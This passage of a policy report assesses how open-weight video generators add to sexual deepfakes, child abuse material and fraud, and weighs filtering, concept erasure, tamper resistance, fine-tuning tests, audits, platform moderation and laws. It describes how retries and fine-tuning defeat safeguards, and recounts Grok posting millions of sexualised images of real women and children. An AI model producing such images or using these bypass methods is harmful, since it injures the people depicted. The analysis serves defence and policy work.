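| One closed service is lax, with open release | 1,000 | 50% | 10 | 1 | 5,000 |
| One closed service is lax, without it | 1,000 | 45% | 8 | 1 | 3,600 |

The uplift is 3,800 in the first case and 1,400 in the second. The lax service raises the total harm from 4,000 to 5,000 but lowers the share due to open release from 95% to 28%. A small uplift can therefore mean either that the harm is small or that another source already causes most of it.

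The formula counts ten clips of one woman as ten times as harmful as one, although the first may cause most of the harm, so for NCII it might be better to count victims. The formula also ignores that some people make clips for others. On the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, a few skilled people made clips for many others, so even a small share of capable users can produce a lot of abuse.

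### Estimates for each harm

Open release should add the most to a harm when closed services refuse the request and the people asking are afraid of leaving records. Both conditions hold for child sexual abuse videos, and the older alternative, a face swap, can't create a new scene. People can also train open models on images of a particular victim, as offenders did with Olivia's. This raises the harm per item as well as the number of items.

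For sexual deepfake videos of adults, the board gives a rough upper limit. Cui and colleagues attributed about 74% of 8,203 videos to Wan and HunyuanVideo, or some 6,050 in 41 days. If the detector was right, the open release of those two model families directly added at most that many videos to the board. It could have added far fewer, because without them some of the makers would have used a closed service with weak filters, another open model or a face swap.

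Fraud is different because scammers already have working face swaps and cloned voices. For investment scams, the hard part is reaching victims. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said that scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram numbered in the millions and had drawn billions of views (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some used AI-made or altered images of public figures. Better checks on advertisers would probably prevent more of this fraud than withholding a video generator would.

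The table gives a judgement of how much the open release of video generators adds to each harm. It excludes open-weight image models and face-swap programs because they add to the harms separately.

| Harm | What people would probably use instead | Likely uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse videos | Face swaps, or closed services that could report them | Large |
| Sexual deepfake videos of adults | Closed services with weak filters, face swaps | Moderate to large |
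| Bullying among pupils | Still images from nudify apps | Unknown, probably small so far |
| Extortion | Still images | Small |
| Fraud | Face swaps, cloned voices, closed generators | Small |
| Political fakes | Closed generators, video editors | Small |

The tools people choose are a partial check on these estimates. Running a video generator at home takes money and skill, so people who do it presumably get something that easier tools don't offer. Offenders on dark web forums avoid cloud tools for fear of being caught, which supports the first row. Scammers have had free video generators for two years and still mostly use face swaps, which supports the fifth row. The evidence for adults is mixed, because 404 Media found that most NCII videos came from closed commercial tools, while the detector results from the later board point to Wan.

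### The Grok episode

The case that most weakens the argument that open release adds greatly to harm involves a closed system, Grok. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok's public account to alter photos of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. Requests soared on 31 December, after Elon Musk, whose company xAI owned both Grok and X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

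Estimates differ on how many of the images were sexualised. The New York Times used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked some by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated about three million from a random sample of 20,000 images, but it covered a slightly longer period and included images of men and children. It also counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its estimate includes many images that were not nudes. Neither method could establish whether the people shown had consented.

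Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January. Five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Kamachee and colleagues give a peak of 7,751 in one hour, which Oh counted on 8 January. But 1.8 million images in nine days is an average of about 8,300 an hour, so either 7,751 was not the real peak or the two counts used different definitions.

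The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes these as "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which is too definite because the total is an estimate and the Center's category is broader than the legal one. With only 101 images in the sample, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate is not directly comparable with the IWF's 8,029 AI items for 2025, all of which analysts judged to be illegal in the UK.

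On 8 January X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later X said nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private. The app also remained free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem continued. Ofcom, the British regulator, was still giving updates on its Grok investigation in October (*Monitoring X's response to hate and terror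 content*, 2026).

Earlier usage data gave little sign of a surge on this scale. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for Grok Imagine, xAI's video generator, and found 0.58 sexual hits for every non-sexual one, compared with 1.39 for Wan 2.x. If these are ratios of raw hits, as they seem to be, Grok was typical of the ten open model families, which averaged about 0.55, though the researchers considered its ratio substantially lower than those of the leading open models. Grok also accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions in their sample.

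The January episode shows that a closed model is safer only if its owner chooses to make it so, though the images were stills and don't show what would happen with video. When a large company allows sexual images of real people, open release adds a smaller share of the harm, as in the second invented case. Grok probably also attracted many people who would never have installed a model or paid for a nudify app, because they only had to type a reply on a site they already used.

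The episode also shows an advantage of closed models. X could reduce the output within days by changing a setting, and it could have done more. Alibaba can't do the same for copies of Wan 2.2 on home computers. Open release can therefore add more to the harm after a closed service tightens its rules, because anyone who wants to continue can still use open models.

### Open models as a group, and one more release

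When a developer is deciding whether to publish a new model, the relevant uplift is the harm that model would add to what existing open models would cause without it. This is NTIA's third condition. Since Wan 2.2 is already available, another model of the same quality would probably add very little.

This reasoning can excuse every developer. Suppose, in the first invented case, that two equally good open models are available, and either alone would be enough to cause 4,000 units of harm. Withdrawing one changes nothing, so each developer can truthfully say that its model has no uplift. Withdrawing both would prevent 3,800 units. NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

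A better model can add harm even when other open models are already available. Because H3 can copy a person's likeness from reference pictures, it could raise both the share of would-be abusers who succeed and the harm each clip does. People who want its quality have no close open-weight substitute. No one has yet counted how much abuse people have made with H3. If many abusers switch to it from Wan, H3's share of abusive clips will rise by more than the total harm does.

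H3's uplift also depends on when a similar model would otherwise have appeared. If another developer would have released one six months later, the uplift is limited to those six months. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* chapter quotes estimates that open models trailed comparable closed ones by six to 18 months. Most of these estimates were for language models in 2024. They suggest that holding back one model usually delays a capability rather than preventing it, though a delay gives police, platforms and lawmakers time to prepare.

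### Is the cat out of the bag?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are still worthwhile even though unsafe models are already available, because most people don't search very hard for unsafe ones and even a modest obstacle may stop teenagers with few technical skills. Early choices about training data can also have effects for years. Researchers found abuse material in LAION-5B, the dataset behind early versions of Stable Diffusion, and its makers released a cleaned version eight months later, in August 2024. But people still use models trained on the original.

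Their main evidence for the effect of obstacles comes from research on digital piracy. They cite one finding that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, and another that moving piracy sites lower in the results led people to choose legal copies. In both cases, determined users could still find pirated films.

The comparison works best for casual users, such as a pupil who looks for a nudify app and gives up if none appears. It works less well in other respects:

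- A film fan who can't find a pirated copy can buy the same film. Someone who wants a sexual clip of a classmate has no legal version to turn to. They may give up, which is better than the outcome in the piracy studies, or look for another tool.
- A pirate has to find each new film, whereas one download of Wan 2.2 can produce any number of clips.
- The 11% to 14% is a rise in sales, not a fall in piracy. It can't be used to predict how much abuse a similar obstacle would prevent.
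- Search engines changed how easily people could find material that already existed. That resembles removing models from Civitai or blocking nudify apps more than it resembles a developer's decision not to release a model.

The Grok episode is more relevant. After X introduced a paywall, which was only a small obstacle, the number of images posted by Grok's account dropped sharply. But the drop doesn't show how many people stopped making images, since they could have moved to Grok's free app, where outsiders couldn't count them. The next section discusses the different versions of Stable Diffusion, which offer another test.

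Obstacles are therefore likely to reduce school bullying and casual NCII. They will do less against the organised groups that trade models for generating child abuse material, because their members help each other and already have copies.

### The benefits of open release

An uplift estimate covers only harm. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework can't decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risks against the benefits or count what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed. They describe five benefits:

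- More people can decide what a model should and should not do. With a closed model, one company decides for everyone.
- People can adapt a model to new uses without sending private data to its developer. A film-maker could fine-tune a video generator on unreleased footage, for example.
- Scientists can study how a model works and repeat each other's experiments. Companies often retire closed models, which makes older results impossible to check.
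- Outsiders can test a model for bias and other faults that its developer missed.
- Small companies can build products without training a model first. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 language models would have cost around $6 million in computing at early 2024 prices.

Krea's real-time generator, which the company built from Wan 2.1, is an example of the second and fifth. Researchers can also generate as many clips as they need to train deepfake detectors. NTIA adds that artists and small businesses can use tools they might not otherwise be able to afford.

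Some of these benefits are smaller than they sound. Weights alone, such as those of Wan 2.2, don't reveal a model's training data. Open release also does little to reduce concentration in the AI chip market.

The benefits of open release, like the harms, should be judged against what people could do without it. A film-maker who could have used a closed service gains only the difference in cost, privacy and control. If another open model of similar quality already exists, one more release adds less benefit as well as less harm. Nobody has measured the added benefits or the added harms for video generators, and the two are hard to compare because the people who save money are seldom the people who appear in abusive clips.

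Developers may be able to reduce the harm and keep most of the benefits. Making an advertisement or training a detector of political fakes doesn't require a model that has learned from pornography. Adults who make consensual sexual content would lose more, because it requires nearly the same capabilities as abusive content, as Kamachee and colleagues point out.

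## What developers can do before they release weights

Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it. Users can delete separate filters, so a lasting safeguard has to be part of the weights before release. A developer can filter the training data, suppress abilities after training, test how easily users could restore them, release the model in stages, or keep the weights closed. Most research on these choices concerns image models.

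### Filtering the training data

A generator is best at producing the kinds of things its training data contained. A developer can filter out sexual content by running a classifier that scores each picture or clip, then discarding everything above a chosen threshold. Filtering need not remove much data. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of image models, kept over 90% of one public dataset at a threshold the researchers considered conservative. That dataset was already curated, so the same threshold might remove a larger share of raw web data.

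Removing sexual content can make it harder to produce NCII, child abuse videos, and fakes for bullying or sexual extortion. It can't prevent fraud or political fakes. A fake video of an executive ordering a transfer, for example, shows a clothed person talking, which legitimate users also need a video generator to produce. A filter would stop such fakes only if it removed people altogether, and few customers would want a model that can't generate people. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that used such a filter for an early image model and then could not get it to produce any people.

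A developer's claim to have filtered its training data is not very informative unless it includes the score above which the developer removed material. Alibaba devotes one sentence of its technical report on Wan 2.1 to scoring and filtering all the training data for sexual content, yet Wan became the most popular family of open models for sexual video. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and got no reply.

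### The Stable Diffusion comparison

The best evidence on filtering comes from three generations of Stability AI's image model. The company trained Stable Diffusion 1.x on web data with little filtering and began releasing it in August 2022. It removed adult content from the training data for version 2.0, released that November. Stable Diffusion XL followed in July 2023, and its technical report did not discuss sexual content in the data.

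Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each on Civitai and gave the ratio of sexual models to others. The third column is the number of sexual models divided by that ratio.

| Version | Sexual models | Other models, approximately | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x, little filtering | 37,075 | 75,700 | 0.49 |
| 2.x, filtered | 186 | 930 | 0.20 |
| XL, filtering not disclosed | 19,015 | 27,600 | 0.69 |

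Between versions 1 and 2, the number of sexual models fell by 99.5%, but the number of other models also fell by almost 99%, because people hardly used version 2 for anything. Version 2 had 930 other models. At version 1's ratio, it would also have had about 456 sexual ones, but it had 186, which is 59% fewer.

That 59% may understate the effect, because the filter was partly why people avoided version 2. One Reddit user said it was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". But version 2 was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, and Stability AI had replaced the component that processes prompts. The filter's effect on version 2 was probably between 59% and 99.5%, but these other changes make even the lower figure uncertain.

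Version XL adds less evidence than it seems to, because Kamachee and colleagues infer partly from the rise in sexual use that Stability AI resumed training on sexual content. The company hasn't confirmed that it did.

The comparison also doesn't show that filtering reduced the total amount of abuse. Version 1 was still available, so people who wanted sexual content could keep using it. Few trained version 2 to produce such content, but they had little reason to try. Nobody knows how many would have done so if every good model had been filtered. This may discourage developers from filtering, since a company that filters alone can lose users to less careful rivals.

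### Why filtering is weaker against child abuse material

Removing abuse images from the training data is necessary but not enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. In *Position* (2026), Kale, Portnoff and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none showing both. The models could still produce blonde people in glasses. A model that has learned to depict children and adult sexual content might combine those too. Child-safety groups therefore advise developers who keep adult content to remove depictions of children from the same datasets. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) also warns that ordinary adult-content filters can miss abuse images, so developers need specialised tools to find them.

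Creţu and colleagues tested how well removing images of children from training data works. They compared more than 20 automatic detection methods, and the best found 94% of the children. At that rate, filtering a dataset with 50 million pictures of children would leave three million. The researchers then trained image models on filtered data, using "a child wearing glasses" as a legal stand-in for abuse material. It took at most 12 prompts to produce such a picture with high probability.

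Such a small number of prompts was enough because a user can try again after a failure. If each prompt independently works with probability r, then at least one of n prompts works with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 25%, the chance that at least one of 12 prompts works is 97%. A filter has to make r very small before having to retry becomes a serious obstacle.

The filter had some effect: the children in the pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Fine-tuning removed most of that protection. The age gap shrank to two years, and the filtered models needed about as many prompts as the unfiltered ones. Fine-tuning could restore the ability to depict children even after perfect filtering. Filtering also made the models less useful to ordinary users, because they were worse at producing playgrounds, or young women when a prompt asked for a "woman" or "mother".

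Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering children out of training data give open-weight models no protection. Kamachee and colleagues say that filtering out sexual content substantially raises the barriers to misuse. Besides studying different filters, Creţu's team asks whether someone willing to fine-tune a model can succeed, while Kamachee's asks how many people will bother. One person can fine-tune a model and share the result as an add-on called a LoRA, so the barrier may last only until somebody publishes a good one. Filtering should therefore deter casual users more than organised offenders, especially if such add-ons are hard to find.

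### Suppressing abilities after training

Developers can also change a finished model so that it stops producing a particular thing, which researchers call unlearning or concept erasure. One approach trains the model a little further so that prompts for the unwanted concept produce something else. Another calculates a change to the weights directly. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, but people who download the model can switch those off.

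Unlearning takes less compute than retraining a model from scratch on filtered data, but it can reduce quality. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) reports tests on CogVideoX in which one earlier method cut the average score for the presence of ten unwanted objects, such as a parachute, from 56.2 to 7.4, but also lowered a measure of image quality from 0.55 to 0.39.

Erasure is harder in video because an erased concept can reappear partway through a clip. *FADE* (2026) finds this in earlier methods that suppress the concept equally in every frame, and proposes one that takes account of individual frames and can erase several concepts at once. Erasure may also hide an ability without removing it. *PROBE* (2026) partly recovered erased sexual content from several video models.

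Developers can erase named people from a model, so concept erasure can in principle help prevent fraud and political fakes, which a filter for sexual content can't. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* tested erasing five public figures from the small Wan 2.2. But a developer can't list every company executive or local candidate. In image-to-video mode, the user's photo supplies the likeness, so erasing a name may achieve little.

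Users can undo erasure by accident. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that erased concepts could return to image models after fine-tuning on unrelated subjects. Some parts of the network tend to return to their original behaviour during fine-tuning, which weakens any erasure that depends on them. The researchers' method leaves those parts alone and changes others. They also propose that developers check whether an erasure survives ordinary fine-tuning, as well as whether it works at release.

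### Resisting deliberate fine-tuning

A stronger form of unlearning is meant to make the model hard to retrain to produce harmful pictures. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two kinds of training step. One keeps the model good at making harmless pictures. The other makes it bad at making harmful ones and uses noise to replace the internal patterns it would need to relearn them.

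They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 40 sexual images divided between the defence and a simulated attack. After 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of hostile fine-tuning, the model still produced noise or failed pictures, but it could learn harmless subjects. A model protected only by ordinary erasure quickly regained its ability to produce explicit content.

The test ended at 2,500 steps, so it doesn't show when the defence would fail. Hobbyists often train for longer. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) examined sexual LoRAs from Civitai and found medians of 1,776 training steps and 590 training images. A quarter had 4,000 steps or more. Steps in different setups aren't directly comparable, but a useful defence would probably have to withstand training on far more data than Abdalla and colleagues used.

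GIFT was less robust in another test, on artists' styles, where it completely blocked a style for only about 600 steps before the model began to copy its training pictures. Abdalla and colleagues say their method handles one concept at a time and doesn't guarantee full protection. The result may not carry over to video, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 is small. It has 860 million parameters, compared with about 14 billion in each network of the large Wan 2.2.

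Kale and colleagues note that methods of this kind often require training on the material they are meant to block, and the law generally bars developers from training on abuse images.

### Testing the model as an attacker would

Most safety tests consist of prompting a model and checking its output. This is close to what a real abuser could do with a closed model, but an abuser can also fine-tune an open-weight model, so the developer needs to fine-tune a copy and see how soon the safeguards fail. A video developer could do this with lawful adult content and compare the effort with that needed to get the same result from models already available. Kamachee and colleagues cite a precedent from OpenAI, which in 2025 tested its open-weight language models under harmful fine-tuning.

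Creţu and colleagues offer a way to state the result. A model is secure against a given attack if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time it takes to adapt the model, t₂ is the time to generate and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts needed to succeed with a chosen probability. The developer sets t_max, perhaps at 20 years. Adapting an open-weight model should ideally take about as much effort as training one from scratch. Existing methods can adapt a model in less than an hour, so current safeguards fall far short of that standard.

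Testing costs little compared with training a video generator, but it only measures the problem. A developer who finds that the safeguards fail within an hour still has to improve them, delay the release or accept the risk.

Testing for child abuse material is much harder. In the United States it is illegal to generate it intentionally, even as a test. According to Kale and colleagues, only law enforcement may do so, and police may lack the money or expertise to assess AI models. Hotlines such as NCMEC and the IWF can hold abuse images but can't test whether a model makes them. Developers therefore test something similar or avoid the subject.

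### An audit that produces no images

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, have found a way round part of this problem. Their method checks whether someone made a LoRA for producing abuse material, without generating a picture:

1. The auditor attaches the LoRA to its base model and feeds in random noise, with no prompt.
2. The model runs through its denoising steps while the auditor records the numbers in some of its internal layers.
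3. Averaging these numbers over many noise samples gives a signature of how the LoRA changes the model. The auditor never converts the result into an image.
4. A classifier compares the signature with those of LoRAs whose purpose is already known.

Authorised organisations kept custody of the abuse LoRAs used in the study. The method identified all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and all 74 for Flux. Because these samples are small, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 85% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 96% for Flux. The researchers warn against reading the results as near-perfect detection in practice.

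False alarms could be a bigger problem. The method wrongly flagged under 1% of non-sexual LoRAs for the two Stable Diffusion models but 4.21% of those for Flux. At that rate, checking 100,000 harmless Flux LoRAs would produce about 4,200 false alarms, and staff could not lawfully generate test images to check them. The Flux test may have been less accurate because security constraints limited it to four noise samples per LoRA, compared with 512 for the others.

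The method also withstood attempts to disguise LoRAs by rescaling their weights, while a simpler classifier did much worse. But the researchers tested only LoRAs for image models, and they say it is unclear whether the method can assess a base model. A developer therefore can't yet use it to clear a new video generator for release, and it is more useful to sites that host other people's LoRAs.

NCII poses a different problem, because a model's weights cannot show whether the person in a picture consented. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests combining this kind of audit with methods that detect whether a model depicts a particular person, but leaves this for future work.

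### Releasing in stages

A developer can first offer a model as a hosted service, watch how people misuse it, fix what it can, and publish the weights later. If customers can fine-tune the model through the service, the developer can also see some of what users would do with the weights. This staged release can reveal every kind of misuse, including fraud and political fakes, because the developer can examine all the requests.

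Hosting a model and monitoring its users costs money, which is harder on a university or small company than on Alibaba. Rivals may also publish first. The most careful abusers will wait for the weights, so a trial period with few incidents doesn't prove that a model is safe.

The trial also has to last long enough for the developer to learn from it. MiniMax launched H3 as a hosted service three days before it published the weights, which is hardly enough time to find a pattern of abuse, let alone retrain the model.

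### Keeping the weights closed

A developer that keeps its weights closed can keep filtering requests, banning users and correcting mistakes. No other choice gives the developer lasting control over every harm discussed so far, though users lose the benefits of open release. OpenAI kept its image generator DALL-E 2 closed in 2022, filtered the training data and blocked prompts for explicit content and celebrities. Researchers found ways to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it to make NCII on a large scale. Stable Diffusion, released openly four months later, became a leading tool for making NCII.

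The two companies differed in more than openness, and Grok shows that a closed service can also cause harm when its owner allows sexual images. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) compared two commercial image-to-video models with three open ones and found the commercial models safer overall. Part of this advantage may come from weaker performance, because a model still counts as safe if it avoids harmful output only by failing to follow the request. The model with the best safety score had limited ability to follow instructions.

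Video developers are not generally moving towards closed weights. Alibaba has kept its flagship models closed since Wan 2.2, but MiniMax and Lightricks both released new weights in August 2026. Alibaba's reasons are unclear. An obvious commercial reason is to sell access to its best model, and nothing suggests that abuse was the deciding factor.

### What developers report doing

Kamachee and colleagues looked for these measures in the technical reports of ten open video model families. They found no mention of unlearning, tamper resistance, staged release or tests under fine-tuning. The table shows what little they did find.

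| Family | Filtering of sexual data | Tests for sexual content | Licence mentions NCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | One sentence | No | No |
| Stable Video Diffusion | No | No | Two sections |
| HunyuanVideo | No | No | One bullet point |
| LTX-Video | No | No | No |
| SeedVR2 | No | No | No |
| CogVideoX | Yes, by email, no details | Yes, by email, no details | No |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | No | No | Two bullet points |
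| Stable Virtual Camera | No | No | Two sections |
| Cosmos | No | Yes, including child abuse material | One sentence |
| Mochi 1 | No | No | No |

The most common measure, a ban in the licence, is also the one a home user can most easily ignore. Developers may have taken measures they didn't report, and the researchers read only English-language reports. But they asked all the developers for more information and received one short reply, from the makers of CogVideoX.

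*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) lists 11 companies that signed public child-safety commitments organised by Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. They agreed to remove abuse material from training data, stress-test models within the law, and make AI-generated content identifiable. Google, for example, reports writing over 19,000 test prompts and evaluating more than 700,000 responses in 2024. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, says its detector for sexual content is about 95% accurate, but that its tools for estimating age are less reliable.

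These are the companies' own accounts, which Thorn did not audit. Most developers of open video models have also not signed the commitments. Stability AI, which made two of the ten families, is the only signatory that developed any of them. Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax are not signatories. Thorn says companies should apply the same safeguards to open-weight models as to closed ones, and invest in protections that users can't easily remove.

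Nobody appears to have repeated the survey of technical reports for models released in 2026, such as H3.

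## What model-sharing sites and laws can do after release

Nobody can recall a video generator once people have downloaded it, but many people who misuse one still depend on companies. They get models and add-ons from model-sharing sites or pay for apps, and they often post the results online. Pressure on those companies can make abuse harder. Prosecutors can also charge people who make illegal material, if the police find out about it.

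### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Payment companies prompted the best-known clean-up of a model-sharing site. Under their pressure in spring 2025, Civitai stopped users from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site still lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer buy its currency or start memberships by card. That month Civitai also banned models made to depict real people, citing payment processors and new laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

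Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had already begun saving copies. The journalist checked the researchers' list against an archive site the users had built and found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about 10% of the total. This is a minimum because people were still uploading more.

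The re-uploaded models had generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. Users needed the archive site to learn whom each file depicted, and casual users may never hear of it, though committed ones can still find the models that way. Tensor.Art, another model-hosting site, then restricted sexual and celebrity models, again under pressure from payment processors (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

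Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the re-uploads. It removed some of the tools that journalists reported in 2025, but many others remained in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

Nobody seems to have measured the net effect of Civitai's ban. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists it as a question for future research. The number of deleted models is a poor measure, because people who had downloaded them kept their copies. Comparing total downloads of the same models on every site before and after the ban would be better, though it would still miss private sharing.

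The ban probably affected still images more than video, because people who use image-to-video generation don't need a model of the target. A ban on likenesses also doesn't cover add-ons that enable a video generator to produce sexual scenes but don't depict anyone in particular. Six months later, Kamachee and colleagues still found Civitai to be the most prominent site for sexual video models.

### The 2026 investigation of Hugging Face

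Besides files for download, Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", small apps that let visitors use a model in their browser without installing anything. Visitors can't switch off a Space's filter the way they could if they ran the model at home, so moderation could work much as it does on a closed service.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a July 2026 study for the watchdog AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested how much moderation there was:

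1. They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture.
2. They took the models behind the top image-editing Spaces and asked each to undress an AI-generated person, using one plain request and no tricks. Seven of nine complied.
3. They put up image-editing Spaces of their own and logged what visitors asked for. Every visitor got an error message, and the Spaces never produced a picture.

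The third test ran for a week and collected 1,081 requests in 33 languages. Another AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. Women were the targets in 95% of those cases. The model classified 6.7% of the sexual requests, roughly 50, as targeting a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person, which fits the shift towards private individuals that Cui and colleagues reported.

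Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not present their Spaces as sexual, but this is doubtful. Every request failed, so some visitors probably reworded theirs and tried again, and removing duplicates might not catch the reworded requests. People with ordinary edits to make also have familiar tools and less reason to try an unknown Space. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. Apart from the code review, the tests covered only still-image editors, so they are weak evidence about video generators.

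Some coverage overstated the second result. According to Engadget's summary of *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes* (Moon, 2026), most of the site's models would make non-consensual deepfakes. The researchers tested nine of the more than 2.9 million models that Hugging Face hosts.

Hugging Face's reply is known mainly from a letter that Senator Maggie Hassan sent the company on 30 July, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Citing WIRED, Hassan wrote that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers use and was working on it. The company also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked for details by 20 August, but no answer appears to be public.

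Even if the company is right about filtering, it could do more. An August update to AI Forensics' project web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. Testing each Space takes much less work than reading every request. The test would also flag Spaces that adults use to make consensual sexual content, so someone would still have to decide which ones to remove.

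### Which companies can interrupt the supply

Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology that help people make, find, share or sell sexual deepfakes. Besides models and apps, they include search engines, app stores, web hosts and payment processors. The cases behind the map give some idea of which interventions work best, though the map does not measure this.

When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members moved to MrDeepFakes, which became the community's largest site, with over 650,000 users. It closed in May 2025, after a service provider it did not name permanently withdrew a service that the site could not easily replace. The site also blamed a loss of data, so the provider's decision may not have been the only cause.

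Nudify services also depend on a few large suppliers. Ding and colleagues cite an Indicator audit of 85 nudify sites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google provided sign-in for 53. A 2026 count found 55 nudify apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's, and both companies removed dozens after press coverage.

These measures don't stop someone who has already downloaded Wan 2.2 from using it, but they could reduce how many people that person supplies, because anyone who sells commissions needs a way to advertise and get paid.

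### What the laws target

Most American laws on sexual deepfakes punish individuals. Only five of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read explicitly target technology companies or tools. The table covers the main laws in the US, the UK and the EU as of early December 2026. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

| Law | Harm it addresses | Does it reach someone running a model at home? | Enforcement so far |
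|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act (content) | NCII, including of minors | Only if they publish or threaten to | At least one conviction; warnings to companies |
| UK offence of creating a fake intimate image (content) | NCII of adults | Yes | In force since February 2026; no case figures found |
| EU AI Act ban (apps) | NCII and AI CSAM | Probably not, if the use is private | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
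| UK offence on nudify tools (apps) | NCII | If they make or supply a tool | Police guidance issued in October 2026 |
| UK offence on child-abuse image generators (models) | AI CSAM | Yes, including possession | Not in force in late August 2026 |
| Arkansas Act 827 (models) | Sexual deepfakes | No, it targets developers and providers | No known case |
| UK testing scheme (testing) | AI CSAM | No | No known authorised tests |
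| EU AI Act transparency duties (labelling) | Mainly fraud and political fakes | Hardly | No known case |

### Content and its removal

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate imagery, whether real or fake. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such material, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency. The rule on identical copies is less useful against generated video, because someone with a generator can make a slightly different clip in minutes, and the victim then has to find it and file another request.

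Platforms that break the rules risk civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, and the FTC has opened a website for complaints. In May it warned 12 nudify sites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its template letter, the FTC objects that the site offers no way to request removal, but adds that it has made no formal finding. A nudify site could in principle satisfy this part of the Act by adding a form and honouring requests, and still sell its tool.

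The first person convicted under the Act was an Ohio man who had used more than 120 AI platforms and models, according to Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement*. Removing any one of them would probably have made little difference to him.

British law goes further, because it covers making a fake even if nobody shares it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force offences of creating a fake intimate image of an adult and of requesting one. The requesting offence matters because most people on the message board that Cui and colleagues studied asked for material and made none. Both offences apply to home use, but police still have to discover the offence. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to punish people who create sexual deepfakes and then make them available to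 the public, but it does not require them to punish private creation.

### Nudify apps

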